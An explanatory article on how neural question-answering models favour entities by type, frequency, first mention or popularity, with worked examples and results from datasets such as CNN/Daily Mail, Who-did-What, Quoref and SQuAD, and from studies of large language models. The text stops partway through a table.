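# Entity-type and frequency biases in neural question answering

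## What question-answering models do and what an entity bias is

Question answering is the part of natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) that develops programs to answer questions asked in ordinary words. Since about 2015, most of these programs have been neural networks, which learn from large sets of example questions instead of following hand-written rules. Many of those questions have a name or a date as their answer. An entity bias is a model's tendency to return a particular name for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. The model may favor a name because it occurs often in the text, appears near the beginning, is famous, or is simply a person's name when the question asks for a person. "Bias" here means a systematic tendency in the answers, not prejudice.

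### The forms a question can take

In *extractive* question answering, the model is given a passage and a question, and the answer is a span, meaning a continuous stretch of the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowd workers wrote its more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted each answer in the text. The model gets no list of options, so every span is a candidate, and a 120-word paragraph has 7,260 spans.

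A *cloze* question is a sentence with a word or name removed, which the model must fill in. Programs can produce such questions automatically from news stories or children's books, which makes very large datasets easy to build. In *multiple choice*, the model picks from a short list of options. In the fourth form, the model gets no passage and must answer from what training left in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this *closed-book* question answering, by analogy with an exam for which students have to memorise the material beforehand. Researchers now often put the same questions to a model with and without a passage, as *NanoKnow* (2026) does, and compare its open-book and closed-book answers.

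The survey *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) illustrates most of these forms with a single line of text, "Einstein was born in 1879".

| Form | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The text and "When was Einstein born?" | The span "1879" |
| Cloze | The text and "Einstein was born in ___" | The missing word |
| Multiple choice | The text, the question, and the options 1879 and 1880 | One of the options |
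| Closed-book | The question alone | Words that the model generates |

One dataset can take two of these forms at once, because "cloze" describes how the question looks, while "extractive" and "multiple choice" describe the answer. For this reason, *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), another survey, puts cloze questions with answer options in a separate class. *QA Dataset Explosion* even treats extractive answering as multiple choice with an enormous list of options, most of them nonsense to a human reader.

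*Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents Who-did-What, a multiple-choice cloze dataset built from pairs of newswire articles on the same events. In one sample problem, the passage reports a 2-0 win by the football club Tottenham at Hapoel Tel Aviv. It first mentions the captain, Robbie Keane, who scored the first goal. Dimitar Berbatov headed the second. Berbatov had insisted earlier in the day that he was happy at the club, but he admitted that reports linking him with a move had affected his performances. The question is a sentence with a gap, taken from a different article: the manager, Juande Ramos, has hinted that he will let ___ leave if "the Bulgaria striker" makes it clear that he is unhappy. The options are Keane and Berbatov, and the answer is Berbatov.

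### How a model arrives at an answer

A reader model takes in a passage and a question together, scores each candidate answer, and returns the one with the highest score. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the language model of that name, describes a simple version for extractive answering, where the answer is a span of the passage. The network turns each word *i* of the passage into a list of numbers, $T_i$, which depends on the word and everything around it, including the question. In training, the model also learns a list $S$ that matches words beginning an answer and a list $E$ that matches words ending one. The score of the span from word *i* to word *j* is $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The model returns the highest-scoring span that does not end before it begins. For multiple choice, the network runs once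 per option, on the text with that option attached, and each run produces one score.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If a model gives Keane 1.2 and Berbatov 0.7, softmax converts these scores to 62% and 38%, and the model answers "Robbie Keane". The same 62% could result from a misreading of "the Bulgaria striker" or from Keane's place in the first sentence, so the cause can't be identified from the output alone.

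Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe a kind of cloze reader that weights every word of the passage by its relevance to the question, then adds up the weights of all occurrences of the same word. A name mentioned five times therefore has five weights in its sum, while a name mentioned once has one. A closed-book model, which has no passage, generates its answer piece by piece, in the simplest case always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

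Two features of this process matter for entity bias. First, the model learns how to score spans in training, and no separate step checks the highest-scoring span against the passage. Second, the model returns that span however low its score, even when the passage contains no answer, unless the designers have provided for a "no answer" response. *BERT* provides for one by requiring the best span to beat a no-answer score by a set margin.

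### Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice tests use accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Extracted answers are harder to score because two people can highlight slightly different stretches of text and both be right. Rajpurkar and colleagues defined two scores that became standard. *Exact match* is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and *F1* measures word overlap with the reference answer. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

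F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer), by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, crowd workers disagreed on whether one answer was "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference and the model gives the shorter one, precision is 1 because both of the model's words are in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because the model gave two of the reference's four words (not counting "the"). F1 is then 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and a dataset's F1 is the average over its questions.

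Exact match and F1 can mislead when the answer is a name. The reference answer to the question of who plays Red in the television series *Orange Is the New Black* was "kate mulgrew". Roberts and colleagues' model answered "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", the same actress, and exact match counted it as wrong. F1 would give that answer 0.33, but it would give "Kate Winslet", a different person, 0.5. Both scores compare only the text of the answers, not the people they refer to.

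### Entities, types and referents

A *named entity* is a person, place, organisation, date or other thing that a text refers to by a name or a fixed expression. Its *entity type* is its category. In the Tottenham passage, Robbie Keane is a person, Hapoel Tel Aviv an organisation, the Bloomfield Stadium a location and Thursday a date. Programs called named-entity recognisers find these expressions and label them by type. Some use a handful of types and others around two hundred, so what counts as "the right type" depends partly on how fine the categories are. Finer types would not distinguish Keane from Berbatov here, though, because both are footballers who scored for the same club.

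An *answer-type cue* is a part of the question that shows which type the answer should have. "Who" calls for a person, "where" for a location and "when" for a date, while the type for "what" and "which" depends on the words that follow. Such cues are useful, and some models are designed to use them. Liu and colleagues describe models that receive, alongside each word, its entity label and a code for the kind of question. In a sentence with a gap to fill, the surrounding words act as the cue. If they describe a striker who is unhappy at his club, for example, the missing name must be a person's.

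The entity type narrows the candidates, but a reader still has to find the *correct referent*, the particular entity that the question is about or asks for. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses a passage in which "Victoria Chen", "her" and "the 38-year-old" all refer to one woman, and a reader must link the three expressions to understand what the passage says about her. Similarly, in the Tottenham question, the gap and "the Bulgaria striker" must refer to the same man, since the sentence makes sense only if the player who may leave is the one who may be unhappy. "The Bulgaria striker" is the only description in the question that separates the two candidates, but the lines that Onishi and colleagues print never mention Berbatov's nationality. A reader can already know that fact, or can reason from the reports of a move and the remark about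 being happy at the club, which fit a sentence about an unhappy player leaving.

### Frequency, salience and popularity

Apart from type, an entity can attract a model's answer in three ways that are easy to run together.

*Passage frequency* is the number of times the text supplied with the question mentions an entity. The count depends on whether pronouns are included. In the printed lines of the Tottenham passage, Keane's name and Berbatov's each occur twice, but "he", "him" and "his" all refer to Berbatov, so counting pronouns gives him five mentions to Keane's two.

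*Salience* is an entity's prominence within the passage, which can come from being mentioned early, being mentioned often or being the main subject. Frequency is therefore one factor in salience, and the factors can favor different entities. For example, Keane is mentioned first and the opening sentence presents him as captain, but the lines that follow focus on Berbatov and his future.

*Popularity* is how well known an entity is in the world, regardless of the passage. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey on building large databases of facts, lists the usual measures: the length of the entity's Wikipedia article, the number of links to it, and the number of visits it gets. Research on language models relies mostly on page views, though what affects a model is how much text about the entity was in its training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*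 (2026) therefore compares page views with exposure in the training data and with the popularity ratings a model gives when prompted. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) also measures how readily a model would produce an entity's name unprompted. It uses the average log-probability that the model assigns to the pieces of the name when no question is attached.

The first person a text mentions, the person it mentions most often and the most famous person in it can be three different people. Suppose a local newspaper story opens with the new president of an amateur football league and never mentions him again. It then names a referee ten times and compares one of the goals to Lionel Messi's. If the question is who lodged a complaint about the match, the answer may be a coach named only once, in the last line.

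### When a regularity becomes a shortcut

Each of these cues has some value. News stories tend to open with the people they are about, and people ask more about the famous than the obscure. *Machine Knowledge* recommends popularity as a starting estimate when a program must decide which entity a name refers to, since most texts are about prominent entities. It also gives an example where this estimate fails. "Trump" most likely refers to Donald Trump, but "Donald" alone most likely refers to Donald Duck, even though Trump is the more obvious choice by fame. Such an estimate is reasonable as long as evidence in the text can override it.

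*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its stock example is a network that recognises cows in photographs when they stand on grass but fails when they stand on a beach. Most cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so detecting grass was a good way to get the label right. Only some possible rules fit the training examples, only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, and only some of those still work on examples from elsewhere. A shortcut meets the first two conditions but fails the third, the *out-of-distribution test*.

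A regularity about entities is a shortcut if it meets three conditions. It holds in most of the training examples, or the model would not have learned it. It is not part of what the question means. And it gives the wrong answer when it conflicts with that meaning. The rule "return the person the passage mentions first" meets all three. The Tottenham question has nothing to do with the order of mention, and the rule gives the wrong answer, Keane.

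Entity type is a harder case because it is part of what the question means: the answer to a "who" question must be a person. The error is to treat that as sufficient and accept any person, or any person named near a few words from the question. When the passage names only one person, this shortcut always gives the same answer as the correct method. The two can differ only when the passage names a second person, called a *distractor*.

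What counts as a shortcut also depends on what the test is for. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A model might answer "Berbatov" without using the match report, because its training text often called him a Bulgarian striker. Onishi and colleagues left the real names in place, which permits this kind of outside knowledge, so the answer is legitimate by their rules. For someone testing whether a model can report what a particular document supports, answering this way is a failure, even though the answer is correct.

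This is why a correct answer does not show that the model used the passage. A model can reach "Berbatov" by linking the gap to "the Bulgaria striker", but also by remembering his nationality, choosing the man with the most pronouns, or choosing the last option listed. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. A high score over thousands of questions rules out guessing, but it does not rule out the other shortcuts if the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, because a regularity that produced correct answers in training will also produce them in the test. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a student who learns a chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam. They advise crediting a model with a high-level ability only where a shortcut cannot adequately explain the result.

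Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. A model that picks Keane may be following the order of mention, but it may also lack the fact about Bulgaria, or score the two men almost equally and narrowly pick the wrong one. Separating these explanations requires comparing a set of questions in which the suspected cue points to the wrong name with similar questions in which it points to the right one.

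## Choosing the entity the passage mentions first or most often

A program can answer many reading questions by counting names. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) measured how many in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, using two large cloze datasets they built from CNN and Daily Mail stories. They made more than a million questions by removing one entity at a time from the bullet points that both websites use to summarise their stories. They also replaced the names with arbitrary markers, so that a model could not answer from what it already knew about a person. A CNN story contains about 26 entities on average, so random guessing would rarely succeed.

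### Counting names in news stories

The simplest rule, *maximum frequency*, returns the entity that the story mentions most often. It is right on 33.2% of the CNN test questions. A second rule, *exclusive frequency*, does the same after discarding every entity that appears in the question, because the bullet point behind the question seldom mentions the same entity twice. It scores 39.3%. On the Daily Mail questions, the two rules score 25.5% and 32.8%.

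Hermann and colleagues also counted how often the answer is among the few most frequent entities in a story:

| Entities considered | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| The most frequent | 30.5% | 25.6% |
| The top 2 | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| The top 3 | 58.1% | 53.7% |
| The top 5 | 70.6% | 68.1% |
| The top 10 | 85.1% | 85.5% |

The first row is the maximum-frequency rule's score on the validation questions, a separate set used for tuning models. On CNN, the rule did slightly worse on these questions than on the test questions. Even so, a model that has learned only to prefer frequent names can narrow 26 candidates to five and keep the answer among them about 70% of the time.

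Hermann and colleagues' neural model, the Attentive Reader, gives each word of the story a relevance weight, called *attention*. It multiplies the list of numbers representing each word by that word's weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to choose an answer. It scored 63.0% on CNN. Their Uniform Reader is the same network with all the weights forced to be equal, so the question no longer affects which parts of the story count. It scored 39.4%, almost exactly the same as the exclusive frequency baseline.

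The Uniform Reader plausibly matched the exclusive-frequency score by learning the same rule, because an average over some 760 words keeps little besides which markers occur and how often. The match doesn't prove this, since two methods can reach the same score by answering different questions correctly. A system built on hand-written rules about who did what to whom scored only slightly higher, at 40.2%, and it used exclusive frequency when none of its rules matched. A fair baseline for readers on these questions is therefore about 39%, and the Attentive Reader's attention added about 24 points to that.

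### How adding up attention rewards repetition

Readers that add up the weights of all occurrences of a name have a preference for frequent names built into their arithmetic. An example is the Attention Sum Reader, which Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, introduced for the same kind of question. The network turns the question into a list of numbers $g$ and each word *i* of the document into a list $f_i$. Softmax then gives word *i* the weight

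$$s_i = \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot g)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j \cdot g)}$$

The probability of a candidate *w* is proportional to the sum of the weights at every position where *w* occurs:

$$P(w) \propto \sum_{i \in I(w)} s_i$$

Here $I(w)$ is the set of those positions. Kadlec and colleagues call this step *pointer sum attention*.

The Attention Sum Reader only chooses among words in the text, so it avoids an error that can arise when a model averages candidate words. Suppose a text reports a UFO over a city "in January and again in March", and the question asks for the month of a sighting. The word nearest to the average of "January" and "March" may be "February". Summing the scores of a word's occurrences is also correct as probability theory. If $s_i$ is the probability that the answer is at position *i*, the probabilities for different positions should add up.

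The network gives some weight to every mention of a candidate, including mentions that have nothing to do with the question, and these small weights add up. Suppose the question is who signed a disputed contract. The story names a director, Novak, four times in sentences about other matters, and a lawyer, Silva, once, in the sentence about the signing. If each mention of Novak gets a weight of 0.10, the mention of Silva gets 0.35, and the other words share the remaining 0.25, then Novak's total is 0.40. The reader therefore answers "Novak", even though the mention of Silva has a much higher weight than any single mention of Novak. A reader that compared only each candidate's highest-weighted mention would answer "Silva".

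If an entity has *n* mentions, each with the same raw score *x* (the value of $f_i \cdot g$), its total is proportional to $n e^x = e^{x + \ln n}$. Repeating a name *n* times therefore has the same effect as adding ln *n* to the score of a single mention. For Novak's four mentions, that is 1.39. Silva's mention has a raw score 1.25 higher than each of Novak's (the logarithm of 0.35/0.10), which is not quite enough to outweigh the repetition. Training can teach the network to separate relevant and irrelevant mentions by a wider margin, and then the repetition does no harm. Summing favors frequent names, but how often this decides the answer depends on how sharp the attention is.

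Kadlec and colleagues give an example in which their reader wrongly answered a CNN question about a film. The entity it chose occurs seven times in the document, six of them with the word "film", while the correct entity occurs three times, only once with "film". They suspect that the word misled the reader, which is likely, but the number of mentions also favored the wrong entity. If all ten mentions had received equal weight, the wrong entity would still have had more than twice the probability of the correct one.

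They acknowledge that the sum "inherently favours frequently occurring tokens", and they plotted the reader's accuracy against the answer's rank by frequency. Accuracy drops significantly as the answer becomes rarer relative to the other candidates. This is consistent with a frequency bias, but they plotted only their own reader, and a rarely mentioned answer may be harder for any reader because fewer sentences contain information about it.

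Pointer summing spread quickly. *Embracing data abundance* (2016), from the same group, lists several later readers that extended the Attention Sum Reader or used it as a component. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, simplified the Attentive Reader into what others call the Stanford Reader, which does not explicitly sum attention over mentions. It combines the whole passage into one weighted total, $o = \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word *i* and $p_i$ is the list of numbers representing that word. It then scores each entity *a* by $W_a \cdot o$, where $W_a$ is a list of numbers that the network learns for that entity's marker. This score equals $\sum_i \alpha_i (W_a \cdot p_i)$, which is also a sum with one term per word. Repeated mentions can therefore add up in this reader too, but the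 network learns how much each one contributes, whereas in the Attention Sum Reader each contributes its full attention weight.

### Removing the questions that the rules can answer

A dataset's designers can make such rules useless by removing many of the questions that the rules answer correctly. Onishi and colleagues did this for Who-did-What, the dataset behind the Tottenham question. They started with four rules that ignore the meaning of the question and the passage. Two of them pick the first person or the most frequent person in the passage. The other two are simple language models built from newspaper text. One picks the name that best fits the words around the gap, and the other picks the last name that is most common in the newspapers. Each question offers only two to five people, so random guessing scores 0.32.

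| Rule | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Most frequent person in the passage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Best fit with the words around the gap | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Most common last name | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Random guess | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The filtering is an optimisation problem. Each of the four rules either solves a given question or does not, which sorts the questions into 2⁴ = 16 groups. Each group *C* contains |T(C)| questions and has a keeping rate α(C), the fraction of its questions that stay in the dataset. Onishi and colleagues choose the sixteen rates to keep as many questions as possible while ensuring that no rule solves more than a share *k* of those that remain. They set *k* to the accuracy of random guessing.

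The most-frequent-person rule solves 61 of every 100 questions. To lower its accuracy to 32%, the designers can keep all 39 questions it misses but only about 18 of the 61 it solves. This leaves 57 questions and removes about 43% of the original set. Lowering the accuracy of all four rules removed 49.9%, only a little more, because the procedure can concentrate on questions that several rules solve, so that each removal lowers several scores at once.

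Onishi and colleagues then ran published readers on the filtered questions and compared the results with the readers' scores on CNN. The Gated-Attention Reader in this table extends the Attention Sum Reader.

| Reader | CNN | Who-did-What | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Stanford Reader | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

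The two readers that sum attention over mentions lost the most, and the Gated-Attention Reader, the best of the four on CNN, fell well behind the Stanford Reader. Onishi and colleagues attribute this to the filtering, which removed the advantage that the summing readers get on CNN from how often the answer occurs.

The comparison suggests this but can't prove it, because the two datasets differ in much more than the filter. CNN questions come from summaries of the passage, while Who-did-What questions come from a different article, and the designers discarded passages that resembled the question too closely. CNN has about three times as many training questions. Its passages are more than twice as long, with about 26 candidates instead of three or four. The readers also got different versions of Who-did-What. Onishi and colleagues replaced the names with markers for the Attentive and Stanford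 Readers only, so the two readers with the larger drops were the two that saw real names.

Onishi and colleagues also made a larger training set with weaker filtering, in which the four rules work more often. If readers had simply learned the frequency rule from their training questions, training on this set should have lowered their scores on the fully filtered test. All four readers instead scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher. They may still have learned the rule, because the extra 58,000 questions may have helped more than the extra shortcuts harmed. A more direct test would compare one reader's accuracy on the unfiltered questions that the frequency rule gets right with its accuracy on those that the rule gets wrong.

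### The main entity of a Wikipedia paragraph

A similar comparison exists for a later dataset and stronger models. *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 24,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Answering them should require *coreference resolution*, the linking of expressions that refer to the same thing. In one plot summary, Princess Diana defies "her mother", and the question asks for the name of the person whose daughter defies her. The answer is Hippolyta, whom an earlier sentence names as Diana's mother.

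Paragraphs like these often have one central figure, such as the subject of a biography or the hero of a film. Dasigi and colleagues therefore checked whether the right answer was the paragraph's *main entity*, which they define in their poster on the dataset as the first or the most frequent entity. The answer was the main entity for 51% of the development questions that BERT answered correctly and 12% of those it got wrong. For XLNet, a similar language model trained on more text, the figures were 48% and 11%.

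These percentages give the share of main-entity answers among each model's right and wrong predictions, but its accuracy on main-entity questions and on the rest is more informative. BERT's exact-match score on the development questions was 58.4%, so it got about 58 of every 100 questions right and 42 wrong. The main entity was the answer to about 30 of the 58 and about 5 of the 42. BERT therefore answered 30 of 35 main-entity questions correctly, or 86%, but only 44% of the rest. The same calculation for XLNet gives 89% and 52%. Both calculations put main-entity answers at about 35% of the dataset, which is a useful check because that share should not depend on the model.

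A gap of around 40 points is large, but a shortcut may explain only part of it. A paragraph gives more information about its main entity than about any other, so questions about that entity may be easier. Dasigi and colleagues do not report how often the models answered with the main entity when the right answer was a different one, which would be the decisive evidence.

They also trained BERT on the paragraphs alone, without the questions. The model almost always predicted the most frequent entity, yet it got 21% of the test questions exactly right. This score reflects what the dataset allows, since a model without the question can do little except pick a frequent entity. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a different model in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*. Their model answered 21.5% of the development questions correctly, compared with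 9.4% for picking a random person from the paragraph.

All these questions had already passed a filter, because workers could submit a question only if a BERT model trained on SQuAD failed to answer it. Wu and colleagues point out that this method is weak because it removes the questions that one particular model can answer, and a model trained on SQuAD may fail for reasons unrelated to Quoref's own shortcuts. Who-did-What's designers filtered against named rules, so they know which shortcuts they suppressed, although a shortcut they did not think of would get through.

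Wu and colleagues took a third approach and chose better passages. They had an annotator write 200 new questions on Quoref passages with many different names and pronouns, so that each question had more competing candidates. The model that doesn't see the questions solved only 11.6% of these, and the leading models of the time scored 13 to 18 F1 points lower than on Quoref. The new questions also share fewer words with the passage and depend more on distant sentences, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to main entities.

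### Answers in the first sentence

A model can favor answers early in a passage, whatever entity appears there. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Look at the First Sentence* by training BERT on only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 was 85.8 on test questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1 on the rest. Over all test questions it scored 37.5, while BERT trained on an equally large random sample of SQuAD scored 85.1, so the small number of training questions did not cause the low score.

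Such models learn to look wherever the answers were in their training data and have no standing preference for first sentences. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on the full SQuAD training set, where a third of the answers are in the first sentence, it scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others, so this degree of imbalance left no visible bias. Models trained only on answers from the second sentence, or only on answers from the third, also did badly on answers from elsewhere.

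Ko and colleagues tried two variations that help explain what BERT had learned. They kept the same answers as before, but BERT's F1 recovered to 81.2 when they cut every training passage down to its first sentence and to 81.9 when they shuffled the order of the sentences. When passages are whole and in their normal order, the thousands of later sentences never contain an answer, so BERT can do well in training by ruling them out from their position alone, which it can't do in either variation.

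Ko and colleagues found a similar effect on other datasets. On NewsQA, whose passages are CNN articles, BERT scored 69.9 after training on the original data and 28.0 after training only on examples with the answer in the first sentence. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, the scores were 78.8 and 56.8. Part of these drops may come from the smaller training sets, because here they compared the skewed sets with the full data rather than a random sample of the same size.

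### Telling position and frequency apart

Ko and colleagues measured the position of the answer, which can differ from the position where the passage first names the entity. A passage can introduce a woman in its first sentence and state the fact that answers the question in its last. Still, the two positions usually correlate with each other and with how often the entity is mentioned. *SWAT* (2018), which presents a program for finding the salient entities in a text, found that these entities tend to occur very often at the beginning of a document and then less and less. The person a news story names first is therefore often the one it names most.

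Most of the evidence above therefore doesn't separate a bias toward the first entity from a bias toward the most frequent one. In Who-did-What, choosing the first person had an accuracy of 0.60 and choosing the most frequent person 0.61, and for many questions they were probably the same person. The Quoref analysis puts "first or most frequent" into a single category.

One way to separate the effects of frequency and first mention is to give a model both cues and then remove one at a time. Chen and colleagues did this with a classifier, simpler than a neural reader, that ranks the entities in a CNN story by eight kinds of hand-made features, including how often an entity occurs and where it first occurs. The full classifier scored 67.1% on the development questions. Removing the frequency feature lowered the score by 3.4 points, to 63.7%, and removing the position feature lowered it by 1.2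 points, to 65.9%. Both drops understate how much each cue helps on its own, because when one is missing, the other can make up for it. The only feature that mattered more than frequency was whether the words next to the entity match the words next to the gap, and removing it lowered the score by 6.6 points.

The data can also encode position by accident. The CNN markers have arbitrary numbers, and Chen and colleagues renumbered them in order of first appearance, so that the first entity became number 1. Their neural reader then learned faster and gained 0.9 points on CNN and 0.6 on the Daily Mail. With the new numbering, the network can infer from an entity's number how early it appears. The gain may instead arise because low-numbered markers now recur in almost every story, so the network sees many more examples of each.

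Removing features shows what a classifier can use, but a neural reader has no explicit list of features to remove. Researchers can instead edit the text, either by changing the order of the candidates while keeping the number of mentions fixed, or by repeating one candidate while balancing the order. They have begun to do this with large language models.

### Repetition and order in large language models

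All the results so far come from models of 2015 to 2020, which researchers trained on one dataset at a time. A large language model learns from a vast range of text and answers questions about documents that a user or search program supplies. It has no pointer-sum step and did not learn from a single dataset with skewed answer positions, but it could still favor whatever its input repeats.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional entity, such as a person or building. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. When each source had one table, the models generally favored the government. The researchers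 then gave the social media side more weight in three ways and measured how far the models' preference between the sources shifted, in percentage points of answer probability, averaging over the orders of the tables.

| Change to the social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, naming two users as its sources | 6.2 |

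The first two changes made all 13 models favor the social media version. With the third, in which two users agree but the text appears only once, they still favored the government version. Almost all of the effect came from the repeated text, although two independent sources should count for more than one source repeated.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that repetition also swayed models on yes-or-no questions about contested topics. Four models were given increasing numbers of documents that opposed their initial answer, either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in every model, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose results are plotted in detail, different pages worked better when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases worked better as the number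 grew. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one document on each side. It may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while most of the web paragraphs in the collection cite no data or experts and may have been less clear.

The problem looks much the same when the answers are names. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three contradictory statements in long documents and varied their position and how often each one appeared. Models almost always gave one answer confidently, without mentioning the conflict. Kurfalı and Östling report strong, consistent biases toward repeated statements and toward those nearer the end. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked for a person's full name in a similar set-up. In documents of about 1,000 words, nearly every reply gave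 only one of the two names. Dropping the instruction to answer with only the name helped somewhat, but models still left most conflicts unmentioned.

The experiments on language models differ from the older ones because each repetition restates the claim that the wrong answer is right. In a news story, a name can occur often for reasons unrelated to the question, as Novak's did. A reader might reasonably take repeated claims as weak evidence, at least if they could come from separate sources, but the number of times a story mentions Novak is no evidence about who signed the contract. So strong effects of repeated claims do not show that a language model would answer "Novak". Testing that requires a passage that mentions a distractor more often without adding support for it.

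In these studies, language models showed no consistent preference for the entity mentioned first. Kurfalı and Östling found that models favored later statements, while Naphade found a small effect in the other direction, with Llama 3.1 70B 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting it came first. *It Depends* (2025) tested references that could fit any of three listed entities, averaging over all orders of the list to rule out effects of the entities themselves. Four of five models chose the last entity most often, with shares between 39% and 47%, and all five chose the middle one least. In a similar test with two entities, the second led by only about four points. These effects seem to depend on the form of the prompt, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

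*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked a bias of this kind while models learned to compare two entities and name the right one. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the effect of order could be separated from the entities' properties. The order of mention, how often each entity had occurred in the training text so far, and the entities' true values were enough to predict a model's choices. Partway through training, a model could favor one position regardless of the answer. Models came to prefer entities that were frequent in training however much direct practice at the comparison the data contained, but they learned the correct method only when the data contained enough of that practice.

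## Choosing any entity of the type the question asks for

Picking the first or most frequent name ignores the question, even though a word such as "when" or "who" rules out most of the passage by indicating the type of answer. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a simple rule, the *type-and-context heuristic*, which picks a span that has the type the question asks for and is near important words from the question.

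Their example asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage reports building work on many palaces and churches, then lists some of the best examples with their dates: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). Someone who reads the passage properly connects the list to the sentence about building work. The rule finds the answer without that step, because "when" narrows the candidates to three date ranges and only 1688–1692 is next to the church's name.

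### A reader built around the rule

Weissenborn and colleagues turned the rule into a small neural network. It considers every span of up to ten words and gives the span from word *s* to word *e* the score

$$g(s,e) = g_{\text{type}}(s,e) + g_{\text{ctxt}}(s,e)$$

To compute the type score, the network first finds the words in the question that signal the answer's type. These are the question word, such as "who" or "how many", or, if the question word is "what" or "which", the first noun phrase after it, such as "year" in "what year did". The network then compares these words with the span and with the five words on either side, which often indicate the span's type, as "president" does before "Obama".

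For the context score, the network counts how many of the nearest 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of the span also occur in the question. It uses both a plain count and a weighted count that favors question words that are rare in the passage. In the simplest case, the weight is the number of times a word occurs in the question divided by the number of times it occurs in the passage. "Kazimierz" would count 1 if it occurred once in each, while a word that occurred once in the question and four times in the passage would count 0.25. The two counts, three distances and two sides give twelve numbers, and the network learns how much each should contribute.

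Neither score depends much on sentence structure, since the network mostly averages the words in a stretch of text. The network still reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development questions, against 51.0 for the model that Rajpurkar and colleagues had published with the dataset, which used 180 million features, many of them about grammar. On the NewsQA test questions, the network scored 36.6, although the ten-word limit excluded about 13% of that dataset's answers. The best neural readers of the time scored about 78 on SQuAD, some 20 points above this simple rule.

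Most of that gap closed when Weissenborn and colleagues replaced the averaging with a recurrent network, which processes words in order. The network alone scored 58.2 on the development questions, and 71.8 when they marked each passage word that also occurs in the question. The finished system, FastQA, scored 77.1 on the test questions without the word-by-word comparison of question and passage that most competing systems concentrated on. The best of those systems scored 77.9.

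FastQA could have learned a better strategy than the rule, so Weissenborn and colleagues checked its answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and they attributed 35 of 55 errors to simply applying it. In one error, the question asks for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low, and FastQA picked the wrong date.

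The errors are better evidence than the correct answers, because a careful reader's correct answers would mostly fit the rule too. Weissenborn and colleagues also concluded that other neural readers mostly learn the same rule, but they inspected only their own system and included the others because their scores were similar.

### Cutting the question short

If a reader relies on the type of the answer, it should do nearly as well with only the part of the question that reveals the type. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, tested this by giving a reader only the first *k* words of each question. They used BiDAF, a strong reader of 2017, on several datasets. One was TriviaQA, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected questions from quiz websites and then searched for documents that contain the answers. Another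 was WikiHop, whose queries name a property of something, such as the country of a garden, and leave its value blank. The scores are F1:

| Words of the question | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
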